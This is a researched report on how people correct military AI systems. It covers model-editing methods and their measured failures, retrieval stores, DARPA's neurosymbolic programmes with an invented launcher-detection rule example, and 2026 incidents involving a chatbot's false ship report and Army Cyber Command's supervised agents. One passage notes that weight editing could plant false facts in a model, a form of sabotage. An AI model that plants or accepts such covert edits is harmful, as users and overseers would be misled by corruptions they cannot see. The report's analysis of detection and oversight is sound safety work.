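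The acknowledgements for MEMIT name Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and Israeli science funds, but no defence agency.

### Locating a fact and choosing where to edit

ROME and MEMIT are based on the assumption that the way to correct a fact is to find where the network stores it and change it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption. On average, causal tracing had suggested that early layers were the right place to edit GPT-J, but for many individual facts it pointed to other layers.

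Researchers used ROME to replace each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, testing the edit at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact should be edited, edits should work best at the layers where tracing had found that fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

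ROME's average score exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, so almost any layer would do, and tracing may have had little left to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

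The researchers suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the network has built up at others. If so, a developer can change a fact in many places besides where it is stored. The researchers still credit tracing with helping to show that edits work best at the end of the subject's name. They tested only short factual sentences and two fairly small models.

The practical way for a developer to choose a layer is therefore to try several and keep the one that works best on test cases. A detailed map of the weights may add nothing. Explanations can still help with repair, because someone has to find out which fact or association is wrong. The altered pictures in Santurkar and colleagues' test help with that without locating anything in the weights.

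### Success rates in realistic use

Earlier tests overstated how well editing worked. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three standard sets and used six editing methods to correct the ones a model had answered wrongly. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model, the corrected answer appeared in usable form only 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier studies.

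The questions were only slightly harder than those in earlier tests. Most of the difference came from how researchers had scored the answers. For example, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the edited model should answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The older tests fed the model the correct words as it went along, so even if it got "Wilhelm" wrong, it could still earn credit for "Conrad" and "Röntgen". They also cut off the answer at the length of the correct one. In use, one edited model repeated the name over and over, and another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st" and then added a false statement about it.

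In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8b, ROME's success rate was 95% when the software cut each answer to the right length and 48% when the model ended its own answers. Adding an instruction before the question, as most real systems do, helped the model stop but made the edit less reliable. ROME then scored 78% with the cut-off and 56% without it.

The realistic scores may understate how useful an edit is to an analyst who reads the answer, because a person can often ignore a repeated name. They are a fairer guide when the answer goes straight into other software, or when the model adds something false that the analyst can't check.

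### Damage from many edits

Corrections usually arrive one after another, so Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 edits in sequence. The table shows results for Llama-2-7b-chat. The last column is the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
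| FT-M (a form of retraining) | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

MEND uses a second network to predict the right change to the weights. WISE and GRACE store edits in added modules and leave the original weights unchanged.

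No method in the table both kept its edits and left unrelated answers unchanged. FT-M retained about half of its corrections but changed nearly all the unrelated answers. GRACE changed no unrelated answers because its edits hardly ever took effect. Across three models, all the methods averaged 9.3% after 1,000 edits. Yang and colleagues' text gives this figure for the methods other than FT-M, but their table yields 9.3% only with FT-M included and about 3% without it.

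When the researchers used MEMIT to insert only 100 facts in five batches of 20, the first batch initially worked well but deteriorated sharply as they added later batches. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes the same decline over longer series of edits. As edits accumulate, other facts in the model gradually change, until the forgetting becomes catastrophic. The gradual phase lasts much longer with MEMIT than with ROME, and a single bad MEMIT edit is less likely to destabilise the model.

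A developer could avoid part of the problem by keeping a list of corrections and applying the whole list to a fresh copy of the original model each time. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in one batch. At the reported speed of 10,000 edits in 7.44 hours, 1,000 edits would take about 45 minutes. But even in one batch of 1,000, MEMIT's success rate in the realistic test stayed below 30%.

Newer methods such as KLOD, described earlier, protect unrelated answers better, though still far from perfectly. KLOD's results come from a different test, so they don't show how it would perform under Yang and colleagues' scoring. Correcting one important fact in a model may work well, but a unit that used the methods in the table to make corrections every day for a year would probably ruin the model.

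### Consequences that do not follow

A model edited to store the fact that a bridge can bear only 30 tonnes may not conclude, as a person would, that a 55-tonne tank can't cross it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that a model given the fact "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" needs a separate edit even for the reversed sentence, "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook."

This is probably because ROME and MEMIT attach the new value to a key that represents the subject's name. In the first sentence, that name is Tim Cook, but a question about the CEO of Apple produces the key for Apple, which the edit did not change. Similarly, editing the entry for a bridge might correct the answer to "How much can this bridge bear?", but a planner is more likely to ask, "Where can a 55-tonne tank cross the river?" That question doesn't name the bridge, so the model may never use the corrected value.

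Portability is a model's ability to use an edited fact in further reasoning. Yang and colleagues did not test it because they were studying whether the facts had changed. Their 38.5% therefore measures success on the corrected questions only, not how often the model would draw the right conclusions from the edited facts. Before trusting an edit about the bridge, testers should ask the model about routes, alternative crossings and vehicles, as well as the load limit.

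### Retraining or a document store

Retraining on new examples (fine-tuning) is the most familiar alternative. In Santurkar and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on one picture did worse than a direct edit. In the language tests, FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, matched or beat the other methods on Llama-2-7b-chat and lasted longest, but it did severe damage elsewhere. Fine-tuning makes most sense when a developer has many examples of the error and enough unrelated cases to help preserve the model's correct answers. It is still the obvious choice for correcting a shortcut such as dark ground.

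A simpler way to correct a wrong fact is to leave the weights alone and supply the right fact in a document. In this method, called retrieval, software searches a store of documents for passages that match the question and gives the model both the question and the passages. An operator with permission to edit the store can change "60 tonnes" to "30 tonnes" in the bridge's entry, and the next answer can use the new figure. The operator can read the entry, see its source and undo the change. The correction also remains in place when the developer replaces the model.

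Such a correction can fail because the search doesn't find the passage, for the same reason that a question about tanks may not trigger an edited fact about a bridge. It can also fail because the model still gives the figure it learned in training, even when the search finds the passage. An operator can tell these failures apart by checking which passages the system retrieved. If the right passage is there and the answer is still wrong, the problem is how the model used it.

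GRACE, which also looks up its corrections and leaves the original weights unchanged, illustrates the first danger. On Llama-3-8b, it scored 99.6% when the question was worded exactly as in the edit, but 3.6% when an instruction preceded the question. A document search engine should handle such a small change far better, because it matches a passage's meaning or words and doesn't need the model to produce the same internal response.

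Yang and colleagues did not test retrieval, though they acknowledge that methods that supply outside information may answer questions better. The case for retrieval therefore rests mainly on how it works. It is strong for facts that change often and for chatbots that many people in a defence department share. But retrieval can't repair an image detector that relies on the ground in an image, or an agent with a bad habit, because neither works by looking things up in documents.

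Sabotage is also easier to find in a document store than in a model's weights. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* warns that its editing technique could also be used to put false or damaging information into a model, and Santurkar and colleagues raise a similar concern about classifiers. Anyone can read a false entry in a store, and a well-run store records who wrote it, whereas a false fact in the weights is visible only to someone who happens to ask the right question. A force that allows weight editing should therefore keep the original model, log every edit and restrict who can make one.

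### Units inside a cyber-defence agent

An agent's habits are harder to state as facts than the location of the Space Needle. Researchers in Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, a UK programme led by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, instead looked for single units that influence what an agent does. The programme develops software that can respond to attacks on military networks without waiting for a person. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) summarises the programme's work on explanation.

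One team tried policy dissection, a method from research on moving agents. The original method matches units in an agent's network to features of its movement, so that stimulating certain units can produce a desired action. An operator could, in principle, make a vehicle turn by raising the activity of the unit linked to turning. This is an output correction because it changes none of the weights, and the agent returns to its earlier behavior when the stimulation stops. To make the change last, a developer would have to build the stimulation into the agent, much as Bau and colleagues switched off units to remove watermarks.

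The UK team applied the idea to an agent that defends a simulated computer network with actions such as repairing a machine. It recorded the activity of units throughout the agent's neural network and worked out how important different units were for different actions. It could also use this information to determine how the agent represented the state of the computer network. If the agent keeps repairing a healthy machine, for example, the recordings might help an analyst tell whether it wrongly registers an attack on that machine or has learned to repair it regardless.

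The recordings don't capture everything the agent observed, because the later layers of its network discard information that seems unimportant. If the agent ignores a warning sign it should use, an analyst may find no trace of that sign in them. The team recommended further work on an additional network, Juvenal, that would give real-time feedback and plain-language descriptions.

Revell reports no numbers for this task and does not claim that anyone steered the cyber agent by stimulating its units. The team's results help explain what the agent does, but evidence from image and language networks is a reason for caution about using them to correct it. A unit that is active whenever the agent repairs a machine may also contribute to other actions, just as some of the watermark units also contributed to the churches. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the unit, check whether the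 needless repairs stop, and count how many necessary repairs stop with them.

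## Reasoning by explicit logic in DARPA's ANSR and CLARA programmes

Editing a network's weights is uncertain because nobody can read them. Another approach uses the network only to recognise things and leaves the reasoning to written rules. The system can then give a proof of each conclusion, listing the rules and facts that led to it. DAIS worked this way when it applied rules to the output of neural event detectors. DARPA has two programmes on such combinations: Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which selected its teams in 2023, and Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), which it announced in February 2026.

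### ANSR and a drone that searches for cars

DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), gives the difficulty of repairing machine-learning systems as one reason for the programme. Researchers had become better at finding defects in these systems but could repair them only by retraining, which might not remove the defect. DARPA did not want to rely on rules alone either, citing Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that is still inadequate for many real tasks. ANSR's developers were to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning so that each corrects the other during training and in use.

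In the test mission, a drone surveys a dense city after a person has chosen the area. DARPA planned three phases over four years, starting in simulation and ending with live exercises, after-action reviews and feedback from soldiers. It wanted systems to lose less than 5% of their performance when testers changed the scene, for example by altering how vehicles move. According to DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is the evaluator.

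One of the teams, at Monash University in Australia, has published results in *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), which describes a simulated drone that has five minutes to find cars from descriptions such as "a red SUV". Neural networks detect the cars and classify their colour and type. A "world model" keeps a map of what the drone has probably seen and applies rules to it, such as discarding any car that appears to be inside a wall or high above the ground. A planner then decides where to search next. The team tested the system in HAMERITT, a simulator that the company STR and Microsoft developed for ANSR, according to *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024).

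| Planner | Vision | World model | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Existing | No | 29.6% |
| New | Existing | No | 31.7% |
| Existing | New | No | 36.2% |
| Existing | New | Yes | 36.3% |
| New | New | No | 40.3% |
| New | New | Yes | 61.8% |

The complete system found about twice as many targets as the existing software. The world model made almost no difference with the old planner but added more than 20 percentage points with the new one, which uses the model to choose where to go. Some of the gain came from ordinary machine learning, because accuracy also rose when the team trained the colour and type classifiers for the task. The simulator also supplied an exact map of walls, trees and roads, which a drone over a damaged city would not have. Even so, about 40% of the identifications in the complete system's final reports were wrong.

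A person could read the rule about cars inside walls and change it. But Cai and colleagues' figures measure searching, so they don't show whether an operator could use the world model to find or repair an error.

### Logic programs with exceptions

A logic program consists of facts and rules. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. If all trucks with long tubes are launchers, then a particular truck with a long tube is a launcher, whatever else we learn about it. People don't reason this way about vehicles, and an operator who wants to correct a conclusion needs a way to withdraw it.

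Logic programs can handle exceptions in two ways. The first is default negation, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. A rule can then read "a truck with long tubes is a launcher unless there is evidence that it carries pipes", and the program withdraws the conclusion if it receives evidence of pipes. The second is to rank the rules, so that the higher-priority rule overrides the other when they lead to opposite conclusions. Logicians call such rules defeasible. An operator can add an exception without rewriting the original rule, and can undo it by deleting one line.

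Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, used default negation and constraints to control a simulated drone. It inspects vehicles, looks for debris, delivers objects and sprays garden beds that have no people nearby. Each decision takes about a second and comes with a proof. The researchers write that the decisions are "guaranteed to be correct and explainable", but this depends on the rules and facts being right. In the inspection task, for example, the drone's facts about objects came directly from the simulator's own record of what each object is.

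One of the paper's own illustrations shows how easily a readable rule can go wrong:

```
unsafe(X) :- on_fire(X), no_fly_zone(X).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". A place is unsafe only if it is both on fire and in a no-fly zone, so this rule would not stop a drone from flying into a burning building outside one. The rule is only there to explain the notation, but an operator would probably want "or". A reader who knows what the comma means can find the mistake in seconds, but others may read the line as a list of dangers and approve it.

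### An invented example: a launcher and a pipe carrier

Suppose a network labels what it sees on each vehicle, and a logic program uses the labels to look for missile launchers. The first rule is

```
R1:  launcher(V) :- truck(V), long_tubes(V).
```

The system raises an alarm about vehicle 7. The operator opens the proof:

```
launcher(vehicle 7)                 by R1
    truck(vehicle 7)                image network
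    long_tubes(vehicle 7)           image network
    no rule that outranks R1 applies
```

The proof is a faithful explanation of the reasoning, and it shows that the alarm depends on only two features. The operator looks at the picture and sees a lorry delivering steel pipes, held in place by a rack. Both labels are right, so the fault is in R1. Dismissing the alarm would be an output correction, and the next pipe lorry would set it off again. The operator instead adds an exception:

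```
R2:  not_launcher(V) :- truck(V), pipe_rack(V).
     R2 outranks R1.
```

The network already has a label for pipe racks and has found one on this vehicle. The proof is now

```
not_launcher(vehicle 7)             by R2
    truck(vehicle 7)                image network
    pipe_rack(vehicle 7)            image network
    no rule that outranks R2 applies
R1 supports the opposite conclusion, but R2 outranks it
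```

Like DAIS's jackhammer condition, the exception applies to all later cases without retraining. But it also lets an enemy crew escape the alarm by welding a pipe rack onto a real launcher, and because the system raises no alarm, no operator will open the proof.

### A valid proof of a false conclusion

The next day another pipe lorry, vehicle 12, drives past in the evening. Its rack is in shadow and the network fails to label it:

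```
launcher(vehicle 12)                by R1
    truck(vehicle 12)               image network
    long_tubes(vehicle 12)          image network
    no rule that outranks R1 applies
        pipe_rack(vehicle 12)       not found
```

Every step follows from the rules and the labels, so the proof is valid, but the conclusion is still false. Automatic proof checking would not catch this. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research* explains that a proof checker can be a few thousand lines of code, compared with a few hundred thousand for the software that finds the proofs, so people can trust the checker without trusting the larger program. However, the checker only establishes that the conclusion follows from the rules and the labels, and does not test whether the labels match the actual lorry.

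The last line of the proof shows the operator where to look, which is more than a heat map would do. However, "not found" can mean either that there is no rack or that the network missed it. Kimbrell and colleagues' software can distinguish these cases because it also has a stronger negation, which requires evidence of absence. R1 could require a clear view of the truck with no rack on it. Vehicle 12 would then go to an analyst, along with every real launcher that the network detected poorly. As with DAIS's jackhammer, no rule will help much if the network confidently misclassifies the rack.

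Training a network through the rules creates another problem. Suppose the developer labels each vehicle only as a launcher or not, and most pipe lorries in the training pictures stand on building sites. The network could learn to report a pipe rack on any truck at a building site. R2 would then give the right answers in training, but with proofs that rely on racks that aren't there.

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, found shortcuts in systems trained this way. Some of these systems were as accurate as their purely neural counterparts but easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs. A person could detect the shortcuts by inspecting the labels the network passed to the rules, and a purely neural system provides no such labels. In their tests on images and speech, combining networks with logic made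 systems more dependable in some cases, particularly when the task involved known arithmetic, but not in general.

### CLARA's case for building logic in

In its CLARA programme, DARPA criticises the usual way of adding logic to AI, which is to "tack" a specialised reasoning component onto a large language model. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that this often means a learned model sends requests to an external reasoner. For instance, a language model might read a patrol report, query a rule engine about whether the vehicle is a launcher, and put the reply into a sentence. The rule engine can prove its reply, but the model may have sent the wrong query or misreported the answer. CLARA's developers are supposed to make logic part of how the model learns and draws conclusions.

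CLARA aims for assurance, which its solicitation defines as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans, based on automated logical proofs" (quoted in Intelligence Community News, *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*). In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, programme manager Grosof (2026) adds that strong explainability includes "fine grained editability". In DARPA's earlier XAI programme, by contrast, explanations would "perhaps" permit correction.

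Grosof's main evidence for rules is his own 2015 pilot project, which checked whether bank transactions complied with a US regulation. He reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, essentially manual process and raised about 100 times fewer false alarms. This supports using rules where they already exist as text and the facts are in a bank's records, but it is little evidence of how well rules would work for identifying trucks in shadow.

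Tighter integration could also make correction harder, because changing R1 would not correct a network that had trained through it, as with DAIS's sound detector. DAIS built that detector with DeepProbLog, which is also Grosof's example of how to combine logic and learning.

### Phases, metrics and limits

According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, CLARA has a 15-month first phase and an optional 9-month second phase, with up to $2 million for each project. Some teams develop ways to combine learning and logic, while others build a software library that connects the results. Each phase includes a hackathon in which the development teams use this library to solve a problem that independent evaluators set. Grosof's example of such a problem involves recognising a target, then checking the rules of engagement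 and choosing a weapon.

| What evaluators measure | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full, with no more errors than the best existing systems | Same |
| Reliability of decisions, including unusual cases | Better than conventionally built systems | Same |
| Kinds of AI that a team combines | At least 2 | At least 3 |
| Computing time | Polynomial when drawing conclusions | Polynomial in training too |
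| Training data needed | Not measured | Less than existing systems |
| Software library | Works with every team's tools | Same |

The verifiability target requires explanations to have levels that a reader can open one at a time, with an "unfolding expansion" of 10 or less. Grosof doesn't define the term in the briefing, but it probably means that opening one step should reveal no more than ten further steps. A proof with four such levels could still have 11,110 steps, but an operator who opened one step at each level would read only 40 of them, provided they knew which steps to open.

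Polynomial computing time means that the work grows as a fixed power of the amount of knowledge. If the power is 3, doubling the number of facts makes the computation take eight times as long. With exponential growth, a single extra fact can double the time. Exponential growth is a serious problem when reasoning with probabilities. Grosof gives the example of 600 statements that may each be true or false. A complete table of their joint probabilities would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, a number with 181 digits. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 entries are enough.

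This time-saving method works only if the groups are independent. If launchers usually travel with radar vehicles and the developer puts the two in separate groups, the system will answer quickly and ignore the connection. Another technique in the briefing saves time by leaving some statements "undefined". An interface would have to mark these statements clearly, because an operator could easily take "undefined" to mean "no launcher".

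None of the six metrics measures whether a user can correct the system. The closest is the amount of training data, since Grosof notes that users will be able to enter knowledge as rules instead of supplying more examples. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that models should adapt to unfamiliar data with little extra training data or through human editing. But a team could meet the training-data target with rules that its own engineers wrote.

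DARPA planned to make the awards by 16 June 2026 and start work on 22 June. On that schedule, the first phase would end in September 2027. The solicitation, briefing and FAQ all predate the work, so they contain targets but no results.

### Conflicts, growing rule sets and unclear authorship

Adding R2 was easy because there was only one other rule. Suppose a second analyst adds R3, which classifies any truck with long tubes near an air-defence radar as a launcher. A pipe lorry then delivers to a building site next to a radar. R2 and R3 lead to opposite conclusions, and nobody has ranked them. A cautious system would draw neither conclusion and refer the case to a person. If the second analyst ranks R3 above R2 to stop these referrals, the false alarms about pipe lorries return near radars, and the first analyst may not know why.

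The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. With 100 rules that support the conclusion "launcher" and 100 that support the opposite, 10,000 pairs could conflict. Software can list the pairs that apply to the same vehicle, but it can't determine which rule should take priority.

Whoever decides will want to know where each rule came from. According to the FAQ, developers should not assume that people will supply the rules, because systems may also learn them from data. A learned rule can contain a learned error, such as the siren rule in the DAIS example, and still look like a rule written by an experienced analyst. Other rules may be translated from plain English. DARPA's CODORD programme is developing software that does this for rules about what people must, may or must not do. DARPA (2024) wants the results to be correct far more than 99% of the time. Even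 at 99.9%, a set of 5,000 rules would contain about five wrong ones. Each rule therefore needs a record of its author or training data, its original wording, its date and the case that prompted it.

Some disagreements are about who has the authority to set a rule. Grosof suggests a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. One questioner in the FAQ asked how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before the system may allow a bus inside the target area. DARPA replied that systems should provide probabilities and show how reliable those probabilities are, such as with upper and lower bounds, but it gave no threshold. Someone has to choose the threshold, and an operator who can edit rules about pipe racks should not be able to change it.

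### Testing after a change

After each change, testers should run the new rules on stored cases with known answers and examine every conclusion that differs. Explicit rules have a clear advantage over weights here, because software can work out exactly what R2 changes for any given set of labels. With 20 yes-or-no labels there are just over a million possible combinations, and R2 withdraws the launcher conclusion in the one-eighth of them that include a truck, long tubes and a pipe rack. Most of the combinations will never occur, but a person still has to judge the ones that might.

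Testers should also run the rules twice, once with the network's labels and once with labels that people have checked. In this invented archive of 150 trucks, the network recognises every truck and tube, but it misses the racks on 10 pipe lorries and reports racks on 3 launchers that have none.

| | R1 alone | R1 and R2, network's labels | R1 and R2, checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers found, of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
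| Pipe lorries reported as launchers, of 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

The last column shows that the exception is right for these trucks, so all 13 remaining errors come from the network and rewriting R2 would be the wrong way to fix them. Whether to use R2 in the meantime depends on whether avoiding 40 false alarms is worth missing three launchers. When the developer updates the network, the testers have to repeat the comparison even if the rules haven't changed, because the labels will have.

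### Whether people will test the explanations

Grosof wants subject experts with no training in logic to understand CLARA's explanations. One prospective developer asked whether automated proofs would be enough to show this, or whether teams should plan studies that need approval from an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on human subjects. DARPA answered that it does not expect any team except the independent evaluators to need approval.

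This leaves room for the evaluators to run studies with people, but neither the briefing nor the FAQ mentions any. The evaluators' listed tasks are to validate the developers' results, design the hackathon problems and judge how well the software works together. They could check the form of an explanation, such as its levels and its limit of ten, without showing it to an analyst. The hackathons won't provide such studies, because the participants are the teams that build the software. XAI's studies had weaknesses, but they included about 12,700 participants.

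In a fairly small but useful study, evaluators could plant known faults in a set of rules and a set of network labels, then give analysts the proofs and an editor. They would count how often the analysts found the fault, how often they correctly attributed it to the rules or the network, and how many conclusions their edits made worse. The comma in Kimbrell and colleagues' rule would be a good first test.

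## Correction in military systems in use in 2026

CLARA's teams were not due to start work until June 2026, and by then armed forces were already using AI that produces no proofs, including general-purpose chatbots. That spring, during the war with Iran, a US analyst used a chatbot to prepare an intelligence report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons, and US forces were preparing to board it when officials found the mistake.

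### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their report relies on four anonymous sources, and later press accounts repeat it. A Defense Department official neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

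Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the sequence most clearly:

1. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo.
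3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. Military officials treated it as ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found the error and called the operation off.

The officials who found the error remain unnamed. They went back to the original data and found inconsistencies in how the report identified the cargo, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026). The ship's name, the exact date and the chatbot's identity are not public, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, nobody has disclosed whether or how the report was checked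 before it reached the people planning the operation.

Calling off the boarding was an output correction. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports the cancellation but mentions no recall of the false report and no change to the chatbot. Without a recall, the report could stay in a database that such tools search, and another analyst's chatbot could find it and repeat the claim, this time with an official document as its source.

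The second use of AI probably made the error harder to notice. The ship report came in a familiar format, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that it marked which conclusions came from a chatbot. In the World Modelers programme, by contrast, an analyst could click on a causal claim and read the sentence it came from. If the ship report had marked the chatbot's conclusions and quoted the relevant line of the manifest, its first readers could have made the check that officials made only when aircraft were in the air.

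It is also unclear whether the chatbot had a learned error at all. Several faults could have produced the same false sentence:

| Possible cause | How an investigator could check | Lasting correction |
|---|---|---|
| A false or outdated database entry | Read the passages that the chatbot retrieved | Correct the entry |
| True passages about different ships or goods | Compare the names and dates in those passages | Make the search software match each ship's unique number |
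| A false association in the weights, such as treating an ordinary industrial part as nuclear | Ask about the same part on other ships' manifests | Retrain the model or edit the association |
| A one-off mistake | Ask the same question many times | None specific, so a person must check each answer |

The military could correct a database entry itself, but it might need a commercial developer to change the weights if, as a former senior official told CNN, the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff" (Hindustan Times, *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*). One-off mistakes would be the hardest to prevent. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before (The Maritime Executive, *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*), but press accounts give no number and don't establish whether the errors had a common cause.

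Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, proposes training people instead of changing the software. He argues in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* that the analyst probably shouldn't have used a chatbot for this task, and that people need to learn when to use which tool. A ban on such uses would be quick to introduce but hard to enforce. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people in the department used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months.

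### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

Three senior Democratic senators called for inspectors general to investigate the ship report and a strike in Minab, Iran, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter relies on press reports for both incidents. According to United Nations investigators, the strike hit a primary school on 28 February 2026 and killed 157 people, about 123 of them children.

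The Western Journal cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on Maven, the targeting system described earlier. This account is second-hand, and the same article attributes the ship story to the Pentagon, which hasn't confirmed that story.

The same article gives two explanations of what went wrong. Tyler Saltsman, whose company EdgeRunner AI develops AI models for military use, blames old training data. He says the building was once part of a military base and that the AI still identified it as one. Lynch thinks the cause may have been bad map information, as it was when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in the 1990s. The senators' letter also mentions outdated geographical data.

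Whether the error was in a database or in a trained model determines who can fix it. If a database still listed the school as a base, someone with access could have corrected the entry in minutes, and retraining a model would not have helped. If an image network had learned to classify walled compounds as barracks, correcting one entry would have protected only that school. The reported findings fit an outdated record better than a learned error, but they don't rule out a combination of the two.

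Maven's users have had some influence on its algorithms, as when soldiers consulted developers about the effects of weather. Rejected detections could also serve as training data. When an analyst rejects a "truck" that is really a shed, the picture and the rejection make a labelled example if the software saves both and the developer receives them.

However, rejections record only false alarms. Retraining a detector on these alone might make it more cautious, so that it misses more real trucks. Approvals can also be misleading. If the software stores every approved target as a confirmed detection, an attack on a wrongly identified building adds a false label to the training data. Developers should therefore use an approved target for training only after someone has confirmed from another source what was there.

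### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command operates and defends the US Army's networks and attacks adversaries' networks. At a conference in Washington on 12 October 2026, its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described its use of AI agents. According to MeriTalk (2026), the effort began in April under a group called Task Force Lexington, with agents for a few jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. The command has since begun planning a complete cyber protection team of agents.

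A human team reviews each agent team's work at a daily check-in. "If there's retraining to be done, then the retraining occurs," Eubank said. Ceder, a reporter at Military Times, reports that a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task without supervision. For now, Eubank says, all the agents' work has a human in the loop who oversees it and can intervene.

This is the clearest example in 2026 of a unit that reviews AI outputs and also expects to change the system. Eubank expects human operators to remain essential to retraining, but neither MeriTalk nor Ceder explains whether operators do the retraining themselves or send their findings to a developer. "Retraining" could mean adjusting a model's weights, rewriting its instructions or giving it new documents. Operators could write new instructions and undo them the same day, whereas a change to the weights would need specialists.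 Neither account gives error rates or describes a test of whether a retrained agent stops making the mistakes that operators found.

The agents' speed makes their work difficult to review. According to Ceder, Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 130 working days. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as the officer took to do it, every two days of an agent's work would need 13 days of review, and keeping up with one agent would take six or seven full-time reviewers. The command must either accept much of the work unchecked or have reviewers check it far faster.

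Reviewers could check only a sample of tasks, but they would need a large sample to find rare errors. An agent that gets 3% of its tasks wrong will still produce an error-free sample of 100 about one time in 20. If the board let that agent work alone on 10,000 tasks a week, the agent would make about 300 mistakes weekly. To show with similar confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 tasks and find no errors. They would have to repeat the check after each retraining, because the earlier results describe the old agent.

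The command also gives each agent the same work role as a human and, according to Ceder, trains it to master the job as the Army trains people. This makes the agent's duties clear, but tests that suit human trainees may miss errors that people rarely make, such as inventing a log entry.

The Army plans to go further with Project Griffin, which would detect malicious activity on its networks and respond automatically within limits set by a human operator. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, expected to announce awards on 16 October to two companies, selected from more than 100 submissions. The operator's limits can prevent some harmful actions. For example, the operator could forbid the system to disconnect a hospital's server. But if the system has learned to mistake routine backups for attacks, it will keep interrupting backups wherever the limits allow.

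### What the rules require

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to The Western Journal's summary, Pentagon policy also requires that military AI be traceable, reliable and governable, and that those responsible have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its data sources and how developers built it. The department uses "governable" to mean, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

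These requirements are about being able to understand and stop a system. An operator can meet them by withholding approval or switching the system off, without being able to correct what it has learned. The same is true of the human-in-the-loop principle in British policy. Stuart Nelson's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), published by LASR, a UK laboratory for AI security research, links this principle to JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules for developing AI. Nelson describes the principle as letting people supervise, intervene or override, but he also includes helping to choose training data, which could produce a lasting correction.

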